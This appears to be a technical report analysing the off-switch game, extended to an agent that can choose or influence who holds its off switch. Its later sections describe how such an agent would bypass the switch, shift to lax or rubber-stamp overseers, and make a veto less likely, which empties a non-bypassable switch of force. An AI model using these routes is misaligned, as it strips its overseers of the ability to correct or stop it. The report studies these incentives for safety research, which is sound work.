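# The off-switch game when the agent can choose or influence its overseer

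## What does the original off-switch game show?

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of an AI system that a person can turn off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game*, and the final version of the paper appeared in the 2017 proceedings of IJCAI, a large AI conference. The model addresses an old worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot reach the goal once someone shuts it down. Researchers can use the model to calculate when such a machine would leave its off switch alone. The paper concludes, roughly, that the machine should be unsure what the person wants and should treat a press of the switch as evidence about those wants.

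The *agent* is the AI system ("robot" in the paper), the *overseer* is the person who holds the switch, and the *principal* is the person whose interests the agent is meant to serve. In the original game, one human is both overseer and principal. This report uses separate terms because different people can fill the two roles once an agent has some say in who holds the switch.

### The game

The agent is considering an action whose value to the principal is U, which is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. The overseer knows U but cannot simply write her preferences down for the agent, so the agent has only a probability distribution for U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

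The agent moves first. It can bypass the overseer and act at once, for example by disabling the switch. It can shut itself down, which has value 0. Or it can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the overseer to press the switch or let the action go ahead. Both players have the same payoffs because the agent's aim is the principal's utility.

| Agent's move | Overseer presses | Overseer allows |
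|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

The overseer enters the model as a policy π(u), the probability that she allows an action whose true value is u. What the agent expects from deferring is then V = E[U π(U)]: every possible value of the action, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is and by the chance that the overseer would let it through. Without deferring, the best the agent can expect is the larger of μ and 0. The gap between the two is the deference incentive:

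Δ = E[U π(U)] − max(μ, 0)

When Δ is positive, the agent leaves the switch alone because it judges that to be its best move. When Δ is negative, it goes ahead without asking if μ is positive and shuts itself down if μ is negative.

### Why a rational overseer is never a burden

Suppose the overseer is rational in a narrow sense: she allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring then yields the larger of U and 0, while acting yields U and shutting down yields 0. Deferring therefore does at least as well as either alternative for every value of U. It must also do at least as well on average, so Δ cannot be negative.

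Deferring improves on acting by the expected harm of the bad actions that the overseer would stop, and it improves on shutting down by the expected benefit of the good actions that she would allow. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the smaller of these two amounts. Both are positive whenever the agent gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, so deferring is then strictly better than both alternatives.

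In an invented example, which is reused below, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and shutting down yields 0. A rational overseer allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Δ is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, which equals the expected harm she prevents (0.4 × 10).

This incentive shrinks, but does not disappear, as the agent becomes more confident that its action is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's four inventors, in which an AI assistant can book an expensive hotel for its user or ask first. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking outright has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range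 is instead −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so the assistant still asks, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

### The link with free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem from decision theory about the value of information. According to the theorem, someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

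Someone who sees the evidence before choosing can pick the best act for each possible finding, while someone who chooses first must pick one act for all of them. The person who looks first can still pick that same act every time, so their expected utility is at least as high, which is the only inequality the proof needs. It is strictly higher unless a single act would be best for every possible finding.

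In the off-switch game, the agent's evidence is the overseer's verdict. A rational overseer permits the action if U is at least zero and presses the switch if U is negative, so the agent learns from the verdict whether U is negative. An agent free to ignore the verdict would still choose to follow it, so deferring captures the full value of the information.

Neth shows that the analogy with Good's theorem fails because an agent that defers gives up the final choice as well as receiving information. The agent in Good's theorem *consults*, meaning that it hears the verdict and then decides for itself. Deferring and consulting are worth the same only as long as the agent would follow the verdict anyway. Rearranging the published definition of Δ makes this exact, although neither paper states the result as a theorem. Deferring beats acting precisely when the actions that the overseer would stop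 are, on average and by the agent's own beliefs, worth less than zero, and it beats shutting down precisely when the actions that she would allow are worth more than zero on average. So an agent defers if the evidence in either verdict would have been enough for it to follow that verdict.

Neth's second hotel case shows how easily that condition can fail. In this case, the user has a small chance of giving the wrong answer, whether yes or no. For the assistant with the −10 to 90 range, booking without asking is better than deferring once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book after either answer. Hearing the answer still does no harm, but it no longer helps, and having to obey it lowers the expected value.

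Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of conditional probability, and that looking at the evidence changes neither its options nor its utility function. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet all these conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can have good reason to refuse free evidence.

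### An overseer who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that rationality is a strong assumption, and they give the counterexample of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in the driving or respond sensibly to one. The argument depends on the child's limited reasoning, and they note that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

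The toddler problem takes its simplest form when the agent is certain that U has some value u. If u is positive, acting yields u and deferring yields u π(u), so Δ = −u(1 − π(u)), the expected loss from a mistaken press. If u is negative, shutting down yields 0 and deferring yields u π(u), so Δ = u π(u), which is also zero or less. (One circulating version of the paper prints these formulas with their conditions swapped.) An agent that is certain of U can therefore never gain by deferring, and it is indifferent only if the overseer is sure to decide correctly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a matching result in a richer setting, where the human communicates preferences and the machine estimates utilities from them. The machine never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human is boundedly rational, the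 machine leaves the switch enabled only when it is uncertain.

However, the agent's uncertainty about U is not enough to give it a reason to defer. The overseer's decision must also depend on U. If she switched the agent off at random, with the same probability whatever U is, deferring would never have a higher expected value than the better of acting and shutting down.

For the ground between perfect judgement and lightning, the paper uses a standard model of a noisy chooser, the logistic policy:

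π(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

Under this policy, mistakes are common when little is at stake and become rare as the stakes grow. The overseer becomes perfectly rational as the noise parameter β falls to zero, and her choices approach a coin toss as β rises without limit. In the ±10 example the stakes are always 10, so she is equally likely to err whether the action is good or bad, and deferring is worth 6 minus ten times her error rate.

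| Noise level β | Error rate | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 12% | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 27% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 38% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 45% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| coin toss | 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The agent stops deferring when the user's error rate reaches 40%, which corresponds to a β of about 24.7. Neth's hotel assistant stopped deferring at 1.2%. The users in both examples err in the same symmetrical way, so the thresholds differ because of the agents' beliefs. The hotel assistant was 90% sure that the booking was good, and the most it could lose by going ahead was small compared with what it could gain.

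*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief and any pair of error rates, so neither the logistic curve nor the symmetry of the errors is essential. It treats a fallible human as a rational player who, with some probability, maximises the opposite of her real utility. The proof of its main theorem gives the value of deferring as a sum of two parts. The first is the probability that the action is good, times the chance that the overseer allows a good action, times the average gain from good actions. The second is the probability that the action is bad, times the chance that she allows a bad action, times the average (negative) value of bad actions. In the ±10 example, the sum is 6 − 6f − 4m, where f is how often she stops a good action and m is how often she allows a bad one. An overcautious overseer reduces the value of deferring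 more than an equally error-prone lax one, because the agent thinks the action is more likely good than bad.

### How much doubt offsets how much noise

If the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can split the incentive into a benefit and a cost:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction)

A correction is any decision that overrides the agent's best guess, either a press when μ is positive or permission when μ is negative. The second term, |μ| Pr(correction), is the expected loss from those corrections if they came at random. The first term is the gain from having them depend on U instead. In it, π′ is the slope of the overseer's policy, or how much the chance of permission rises when the action gets slightly better. The formula averages that slope over the agent's belief and multiplies it by the variance σ², because an overseer's sensitivity to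 U helps little when the agent already knows U fairly well. The derivation uses a standard identity for normal variables to rewrite E[U π(U)] as μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)], then subtracts the larger of μ and 0.

For a logistic overseer the slope is π(1 − π)/β, which can be small because she is very noisy, so that β is large, or because her decision is nearly certain in advance, so that π is near 0 or 1. For example, an overseer who would press the switch almost regardless of the action gives the agent little reason to ask her.

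The formula does not show at a glance where deference stops, because the average slope and the chance of a correction both shift with μ, σ and β. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact line. With a normal belief and a logistic overseer, Δ is zero or more if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

and it equals zero only on the boundary itself.

The proof starts with the case μ ≥ 0, where the agent's best alternative to deferring is acting. The advantage of deferring over acting is then minus the average of U / (e^(U/β) + 1). This fraction is the product of e^(−U/2β) and U / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)). The second factor is an odd function, meaning that it takes opposite values at U and −U. Multiplying the normal density of U by the first factor gives, up to a positive constant, another normal density with the same variance and its centre moved from μ to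 μ − σ²/(2β). The average of the odd function under this new density is zero if the centre is zero, and otherwise has the same sign as the centre. The agent is therefore indifferent when μ = σ²/(2β), defers below that value and acts above it. A symmetry argument covers negative μ, where shutting down takes the place of acting.

The threshold can also be read as a limit on noise. The agent tolerates any overseer whose β is at most σ²/(2|μ|). Doubling σ quadruples this limit, and doubling |μ| halves it. As β goes to zero, the permitted range of μ grows without bound, which gives the theorem for the rational overseer. The rule is also close for the ±10 example, although the belief there is not normal. That belief has a mean of 2 and a variance of 96, so the rule gives a limit of β = 24, compared with the true limit of 24.7.

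The threshold determines only the sign of Δ, the incentive to defer, which can be tiny even well inside the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues give an example with σ = 1, β = 1 and μ = 0.48, just under the limit of 0.5. Deferring is worth 0.49 to this agent and acting is worth 0.48. With a perfectly rational overseer, deferring would be worth about 0.68 (by the usual formula for the positive part of a normal variable). The agent defers in both cases, but the overseer's noise reduces the incentive from about 0.20 to 0.01.

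Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making an agent as uncertain as possible, since an agent with no idea what its principal wants cannot do anything useful for her. In their simulations, the principal does best when the agent is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from.

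Neth bases a sharper objection on the same dependence. The game was attractive because the agent would defer even if designers specified human preferences incorrectly. Once the overseer is fallible, designers have to get the agent's prior beliefs right instead, which is presumably no easier. Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior ought not to obey when it has good grounds to think the overseer mistaken, but nothing in the game guarantees a reasonable prior. The threshold of Agrawal and colleagues gives the objection some force, because σ enters it squared, so an agent with half the doubt it should have will tolerate only a quarter of the noise.

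### What the game holds fixed

All of these results concern one human whom the agent did not choose. Her policy π is a given function, and the agent cannot do anything beforehand to make her more careful, more lenient or better informed. Waiting for her feedback also takes the agent no time or effort.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention some of these limits. They list a second human as a possible complication but don't analyze it. They also point out that the switch is the agent's only source of information about U. Given another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide whether to act. They planned to study whether an agent would manipulate the human as a source of information, and expected that the close tie to the value of information would keep the agent from misleading her about her own preferences.

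Later authors have relaxed some of the assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues put several agents under one overseer and find that agents that would each defer alone may bypass her when they act together. The paper also cites variants in which both sides see only part of the situation, or in which communication carries a penalty, and it leaves games with several principals to future work. None of the variants it describes gives the agent a say in who holds the switch. If the agent had one, it would choose π as well as its move, and would maximise V rather than take it as a given number to compare with μ and 0.

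## What changes when the agent can choose its overseer?

Suppose that several people could hold the off switch and that the agent decides which of them does. Overseer i allows an action of true value u with probability πᵢ(u), so the agent expects Vᵢ = E[U πᵢ(U)] from deferring to her. Asking her may also have a cost cᵢ, such as her time. The agent can still act at once or shut itself down, so the best payoff it can expect is

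max(μ, 0, V₁ − c₁, …, Vₙ − cₙ)

With one overseer and no cost, this is the original game again.

All the overseers judge the action by the same principal's utility, but they differ in how well they judge it. The agent knows each πᵢ, picks one overseer before hearing any verdict, and has to accept that overseer's decision.

Without the ban on second opinions, even an agent that wanted only the best for its principal might appeal every refusal. Take the earlier ±10 action, which is good with probability 0.6, and an overseer who allows half of the good actions and none of the bad ones. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × ½ × 10 = 3. If the agent could take a refused action to a second person with the same habits but independent mistakes, three quarters of the good actions would get through and still none of the bad ones. The value would rise to 4.5, so the agent would always appeal. If the overseers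 sometimes allowed bad actions, appeals would also let more of those through. In either case, one overseer's refusal would no longer be enough to stop the agent.

No published paper appears to analyse this game. The results below that carry no author's name are derivations from the published formulas.

The selection rule is familiar from research on "learning to defer", where a program can use its own prediction or pay for an expert's. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard condition that asking an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected prediction error by more than the expert's fee. The best policy in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) likewise compares the experts' expected losses after adding each one's fee. Replacing prediction error with the principal's utility gives the formula above, although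 nobody in that literature can switch the program off.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published work. Its agent faces a pool of "teachers" who share one utility function, hidden from the agent, but differ in rationality and in the penalty for asking them a question. At each step the agent either takes an option whose value it cannot observe or asks a teacher which of two items is better. In the main experiment, a program recommends AI conferences to a PhD student and can consult three professors. One professor answers at random, one has a β of 100 and one has a β of 0.02, where a larger β means noisier answers (the paper's own parameter runs the other way). Over 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the program earned more when it could choose which professor to ask than when the professor was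 picked at random. With randomly picked professors, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

Choosing whom to ask is clearly worth something, then, although this program only consults the professors and does not defer to them.

### Five overseers

The ±10 action, which is worth 2 to an agent that acts at once, gives a way to compare overseers. An overseer is worth 6 times the share of good actions she allows, minus 4 times the share of bad actions she allows.

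| Overseer | Allows good actions | Allows bad actions | V | Δ if she is the only overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | always | never | 6 | 4 |
| Lax | always | half the time | 4 | 2 |
| Strict | half the time | never | 3 | 1 |
| Rubber stamp | always | always | 2 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | half the time | half the time | 1 | −1 |

The lax overseer ranks above the strict one even though she lets a harmful action through in one case out of five and the strict overseer never does. The strict overseer gives up half of an expected gain of 6, and the lax overseer accepts half of an expected loss of 4. (A more pessimistic agent would reverse this order.)

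Deferring to the rubber stamp is worth exactly μ, because deferring to someone who allows everything is the same as acting at once. Deferring to someone who always presses the off switch is worth exactly 0, the same as the agent shutting itself down. If the pool contains both overseers and asking doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, the agent never needs to bypass anyone or shut itself down, because it can get either result by choosing whom to defer to. A log of its behaviour would show only deferrals, so how often an agent defers is a poor measure of how much oversight it is under once it can pick the overseer.

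### What the appointed overseer loses

Suppose the principal has appointed overseer j and asking is free. If the agent can't choose its overseer, it defers to j when Vⱼ is at least as large as both μ and 0. If it can choose, it defers to somebody when the largest V in the pool meets that condition, which is easier to satisfy because the pool includes j. But the condition for deferring to j in particular is harder to satisfy, because Vⱼ must also be at least as large as every other V in the pool.

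The table shows both effects. When the coin-flipper is the only overseer, the agent bypasses her because acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 1. When the strict overseer is added to the pool, the agent defers to her because doing so is worth 3, and the chance that a harmful action goes ahead falls from 40% to zero. If the strict overseer is the appointed one, the agent defers to her when she is alone but switches to the lax overseer when that option is available, and the chance of harm rises from zero to 20%.

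An agent that can choose its overseer defers to somebody more often, but it is no longer guaranteed to defer to the person the principal appointed. Within the model, this cannot make the principal worse off, because the agent's payoff is her utility and an extra option never lowers the best expected payoff. A principal who shared the agent's beliefs would send it to the lax overseer herself. But people want an off switch largely for cases in which the agent's beliefs or goals are wrong, and the agent uses those same beliefs and goals to pick the overseer.

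A perfect overseer preserves the guarantee. For any policy π and any value u, the product u π(u) is at most the larger of u and 0, because π(u) lies between 0 and 1. A perfect overseer achieves this maximum at every u, so her V is at least as high as anyone else's, whatever the agent believes and whoever else is in the pool. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about rational overseers therefore still holds when the agent can choose its overseer, as long as asking her lowers utility no more than asking the others does.

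If an overseer sometimes errs on values that the agent considers possible, the agent will leave her for a perfect overseer when one becomes available, because the perfect overseer is worth strictly more to it. In the original game, an agent with enough doubt would tolerate a fairly noisy overseer, but that doubt doesn't keep it from switching to a better one when it has the choice.

### Among logistic overseers, the least noisy wins

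The agent is unlikely to have a perfect overseer available. If it chooses between two fallible people who both follow the logistic policy, it always prefers the one with the lower β.

The proof compares u π(u) at each value of u separately. Suppose u is positive. As β falls, the overseer becomes more likely to allow the action, so u π(u) rises. If u is negative, she becomes less likely to allow it as β falls, so u π(u), which is a negative number, moves up towards zero. At u = 0 nothing changes. The product rises everywhere else, so its average also rises under any belief that does not put all its weight on zero. In calculus terms,

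dV/dβ = −E[U² π(U)(1 − π(U))] / β²

which is never positive. The argument does not need a normal belief, and it does not matter whether the agent thinks the action is good or bad.

If the agent's beliefs are normally distributed and asking carries no penalty, this result and the threshold that Agrawal and colleagues proved for a single overseer together determine when the agent defers. It defers to somebody if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), where β is the noise level of the least noisy person in the pool. Removing everyone else from the pool would not change the outcome.

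For example, let σ = 1 and μ = 0.8. The agent defers to an overseer with β = 1 only if |μ| is 0.5 or less, so if she is the only overseer available, it bypasses her. Deferring to her is worth about 0.72, while acting is worth 0.80. For an overseer with β = 0.5, the limit is 1 and deferring is worth about 0.83, so the agent defers to the second overseer if both are available. If μ is 0.3 instead, the agent would defer to the noisier overseer if she were the only one, but it still chooses the second when it can.

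This ordering depends on the less noisy overseer being more likely to be right about every action, which is a special feature of the logistic family. In general, an agent prefers overseer A to overseer B whatever it believes about u if and only if A is at least as likely as B to be right at every nonzero value of u. The "if" direction follows from the same averaging argument. The "only if" direction holds because, if B is more likely to be right at some value, an agent certain of that value will prefer B. An agent's choice between the lax and strict overseers therefore depends on its beliefs, since each overseer is more likely than the other to be right at some values of u.

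### Ranking overseers by their mistakes

The formula from Wängberg and colleagues, already used for the ±10 action, ranks overseers of any kind once the agent's beliefs are fixed. Let G be the expected gain from good actions (6 in the example) and L the expected loss from bad ones (4). Let f be the share of the gain that an overseer blocks and m the share of the loss that she lets through. Then

V = G(1 − f) − L m

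The theorem as printed in the paper contradicts this and its own proof. Its last term multiplies the loss by the chance that the overseer *correctly stops* a bad action, while the proof ends with the chance that she wrongly allows one. The proof's version is right. Of the five overseers, the printed formula would make the perfect one worth 6 − 4 = 2 and the rubber stamp worth 6, which makes no sense for an agent that wants to avoid harm.

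The corollary that follows the theorem has a similar error. As printed, it has the agent act rather than defer only when the sum of two terms is positive. Neither term can be positive, so the agent would never bypass any overseer. Under the corrected condition, the agent acts when G f > L(1 − m), which means that the gain the overseer would block exceeds the loss she would prevent. The agent therefore bypasses the coin-flipper, for whom the gain is 3 and the loss is 2, and defers to the strict overseer, for whom the gain is 3 and the loss is 4.

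The agent compares two overseers in much the same way. It prefers Ann to Bob if the extra gain Ann allows is larger than the extra loss.

Defining f and m as shares of *value* matters. Wängberg and colleagues instead multiply the average stakes by the plain probability of a mistake, given that the action is good or given that it is bad, which is exact only if mistakes are equally likely at high and low stakes. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19, equally often, and an overseer stops all the small ones and none of the large ones. She is wrong about half of the good actions but blocks only a twentieth of the gain. If the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, she lets through an expected gain of 5.7, whereas the calculation from the plain error rate would give 3. Logistic overseers also make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, so plain error rates make them look worse than they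 are.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object to another part of the same analysis. They find it counterintuitive to model mistakes as the choices of someone who minimises her own utility, and the model does fit a tired or distracted person poorly. This doesn't affect the ranking, because V depends only on what the overseer allows, not on why she allows it.

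### When asking costs something

The formulas also give the largest loss in the principal's utility that an agent would accept to change its overseer. With overseer j in place, the agent can already get the largest of μ, 0 and Vⱼ, so switching to overseer i is worth Vᵢ minus that amount. An agent under the strict overseer would accept a loss of up to 1 to switch to the lax one and up to 3 to switch to the perfect one.

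An agent overseen by the coin-flipper would give up at most 4 to have the perfect overseer instead, because it can always bypass the coin-flipper and get 2. If engineers made the switch impossible to bypass but still let the agent choose its overseer, it would give up as much as 5. Making the switch more secure can therefore make the choice of who holds it more valuable to the agent.

Fees can also change which overseer the agent picks. The perfect overseer is worth 2 more than the lax one, so the agent picks the lax one if the perfect one charges over 2 more. If every overseer charges more than she adds, the agent acts alone. This can happen even when fees are quite low. In the example with σ = 1 and μ = 0.8, the overseer with β = 0.5 adds only about 0.03 to the value of acting, and a perfect overseer would add only 0.12. Any fee above zero also breaks the guarantee for the perfect overseer,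 since an agent that is confident enough in its action will gain less from her than she charges.

Freedman and Gleave (2022) reached this conclusion for a single overseer in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games, including the off-switch game, in which a human and an AI share a utility function that only the human knows.) They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. An optimal agent weighs the drawbacks of asking each question against the value of the answer, so it will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving the human a chance to stop it, though it would still shut off if told to. Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether such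 behaviour counts as deference, but they think it may be what people want from an assistant.

Their post also contains a less obvious problem. People make more mistakes when they judge long, complicated plans. One remedy is for the agent to ask about short, simple steps, but the number of questions then grows in proportion to the length of the task. In the extended game, this remedy raises V by making the overseer more reliable, but it also raises the cost of asking.

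The vaccine-testing experiment of Freedman and colleagues shows how costs can make asking less rewarding than not asking. The "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of different accuracy and price, and the agent had to decide when to test patients and which vaccine to give them. A baseline that picked vaccines at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more on average than the agent that selected its tests, although the baseline never identified the best vaccine.

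Costs need not push the agent away from oversight, however. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats them as something designers can set. In its repeated version of the off-switch game, the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while one human chooses whether to trust it or step in. In a simulated grid with lava, the human did not know the agent's goal and could only substitute a random move that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it finished its task without any safety violations. So an overseer who knows very little can be worth asking if she reliably prevents the worst mistakes and the agent asks her at the right moments.

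Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an exact threshold for a case in which the agent knows something that the human does not. A warehouse robot has detected a failing shelf bracket and knows that its planned grasp will bring the stack down. The damage would be worth −840 to an operator who cares about it, but the robot is not sure that this operator does. It should ask if the chance that she would object exceeds

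cost of asking / (harm averted − cost of oversight)

With a cost of 100 for asking and none for oversight, the robot gains by asking if it thinks the chance that she would object is above 100/840, or about 12%. If it puts that chance at 50%, asking is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 more than going ahead.

This holds only if the operator takes the request itself as a warning. An operator who ignores that signal and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard expects the grasp to be worth +49, so she approves it. Asking her would lower the robot's payoff by 100 with no benefit, so the robot does not ask, and the stack falls. Tong considers one operator at a time. If one operator of each kind were on shift, the robot would choose the one who takes requests as warnings, and it would give up as much as 320, on top of the usual 100, to reach her.

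## When does the agent prefer an overseer who will not press the switch?

An agent could favour a lenient overseer for either of two reasons. A *value learner*, which cares only about the principal's utility and is unsure what that is, may be confident that its action is good and so expect most presses of the switch to be mistakes. An *approval seeker* gains from being allowed to act, whatever the action is worth to the principal. The two kinds of agent often choose the same overseer.

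### Responsiveness and presses

For a value learner, the answer follows from the formula for Δ that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived. If μ is positive and the agent's belief about U is normal, adding μ back to Δ gives the value of deferring:

V = μ + σ²E[π′] − μ Pr(press)

The first term is the same for every overseer, so the agent compares overseers on the other two: the gain from decisions that depend on U, called *responsiveness*, and the loss that the presses would cause if they were random. An overseer who presses often can still be the best choice if she is responsive enough to make up for that loss.

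If the agent's belief about U is not normally distributed, the covariance between U and π(U) replaces σ²E[π′], and the rest of the formula stays the same. For the action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, the five overseers compare as follows.

| Overseer | Chance of a press | Gain from responsiveness | Loss from presses | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
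| Lax | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Strict | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Rubber stamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The agent ranks the perfect overseer first, even though she presses the switch twice as often as the lax one. The lax and strict overseers are equally responsive, so the agent prefers the lax one only because she presses it less often.

The agent's uncertainty determines how much each term matters. Suppose μ is 1 and the agent can choose between a careful overseer and an easygoing one. The careful overseer misjudges 10% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. The easygoing overseer allows every good action but stops only 20% of the bad ones.

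| σ | Careful: chance of a press | Careful: V | Easygoing: chance of a press | Easygoing: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.90 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.97 | 3% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.22 | 6% | 1.08 |

When σ is small, the agent has little doubt about the value of its action. It prefers the easygoing overseer because it expects the careful one to do almost nothing except block good actions by mistake. Once σ passes about 1.3, the harm the careful overseer prevents outweighs those mistakes, and the agent prefers her even though she presses the switch far more often.

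An agent that is certain its action is good can only lose if the overseer presses the switch, so it prefers overseers who are less likely to press it for that action. The perfect overseer and the rubber stamp tie for first place, because the agent is sure that the perfect overseer would also allow the action. But if the agent suspects even slightly that she might press, it prefers the rubber stamp. An agent that is nearly certain can also prefer the rubber stamp. For example, the hotel assistant that put a booking's value between −10 and 90 expects a gain of 40.5 from good bookings and a loss of 0.5 from bad ones. It would rather have a rubber stamp than an overseer who stops every bad booking but also blocks good bookings that account for more than about 1.2% of that gain.

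Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in a veto. A lower chance of a veto helps such an agent whatever its goal, as long as that goal doesn't depend on the overseer's own welfare. Clark argues that a goal of promoting human welfare rules out killing the overseers but leaves the agent free to make a veto less likely by means that harm nobody. Clark adds that the agent has an incentive to do so only if some means would gain it more than it gives up. An agent with the right to choose its overseer would give up very little by using that right to make a veto less likely.

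Clark's "settled" requires the agent to be sure both of its goal and that it is pursuing that goal correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that knew the principal's utility function exactly could still choose a disastrous action if it lacked some fact that the principal had. An agent that takes this possibility seriously is uncertain about U and still has a reason to want a responsive overseer.

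### Appointing a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp allows everything, so deferring to one is worth μ, the same as acting at once. A value learner that can bypass its overseers therefore never strictly gains by appointing a rubber stamp.

This changes if engineers make the switch impossible to bypass but let the agent appoint the overseer. The agent can then only shut down or defer to someone. If μ is positive and every other overseer is worth less than μ, the agent appoints the rubber stamp and gets what bypassing would have given. If only the coin-flipper is available, the ban on bypassing reduces the agent's payoff from 2 to 1. Adding a rubber stamp brings the payoff back to 2, and the action always goes ahead, as it would without the ban.

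This can happen even if no overseer in the pool allows every action. An overseer who allows a random 95% of actions is worth 1.9 to the agent, so the agent recovers nine tenths of the value it lost to the ban. A ban on bypassing the overseer therefore achieves little if the agent can appoint people who rarely press the switch.

A value learner appoints a rubber stamp only when it would otherwise have wanted to bypass everyone in the pool. One way to prevent this is to add a lenient overseer who pays some attention. An overseer who allows every good action and stops one bad action in ten is worth 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, which is more than the rubber stamp is worth. She is worth more under any belief that leaves some chance of harm, because she preserves all of the gain and prevents some of the loss.

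### Why an optimist chooses leniency

Which overseer the agent prefers depends on its prior belief about the action. When the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, the lax overseer is worth 4 and the strict one is worth 3, so the agent prefers the lax one. When the chance is 0.4, the expected gain from good actions is 4 and the expected loss from bad ones is 6. The lax overseer is then worth 4 − 3 = 1 and the strict one is worth 2, so the agent prefers the strict one.

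The agent's preference reverses exactly where μ changes sign. The lax overseer lets through the whole gain G and half of the loss L, while the strict one lets through half of the gain and none of the loss. The difference between them is (G − L)/2, or μ/2, for any belief about U. The agent therefore prefers the overseer who errs towards permission if it expects its action to do good on balance, and the one who errs towards refusal if it expects harm.

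If the agent could choose an overseer for each action, it would send the promising actions to the lax overseer and the doubtful ones to the strict overseer. Suppose half of its actions have a 0.6 chance of being good and half have a 0.4 chance. Using either overseer alone is worth an average of 2.5 per action, and choosing between them for each action raises the average to 3.

Political scientists and economists found the same pattern in people's choice of advisers. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek out advice that leans towards the option she already favours, even if that advice is neither cheaper nor enjoyable in itself. Suen explains why in *The self-perpetuation of biased beliefs* (2004). Someone with a strong prior belief needs strong evidence to change her mind. An adviser who recommends the alternative on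 weak evidence is of little use to her, because she would not follow the advice.

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) describes choosing a news source as a form of delegation. News is useful to a reader only if it can affect what she does, and a reader who does whatever a yes-or-no report recommends has in effect let the outlet decide. She therefore wants an outlet that turns the facts into recommendations the way she would. This explanation fits the off-switch game even better, because the agent hands over the decision outright.

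A version of their model shows how far this can go. Suppose an overseer sees a noisy score for each action and allows any action whose score clears her bar. The scores of good actions follow a normal distribution centred on 1, and those of bad actions follow one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If good actions are worth 10, bad ones are worth −10 and the agent gives an action a chance p of being good, it wants her to set the bar at

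½ ln((1 − p)/p)

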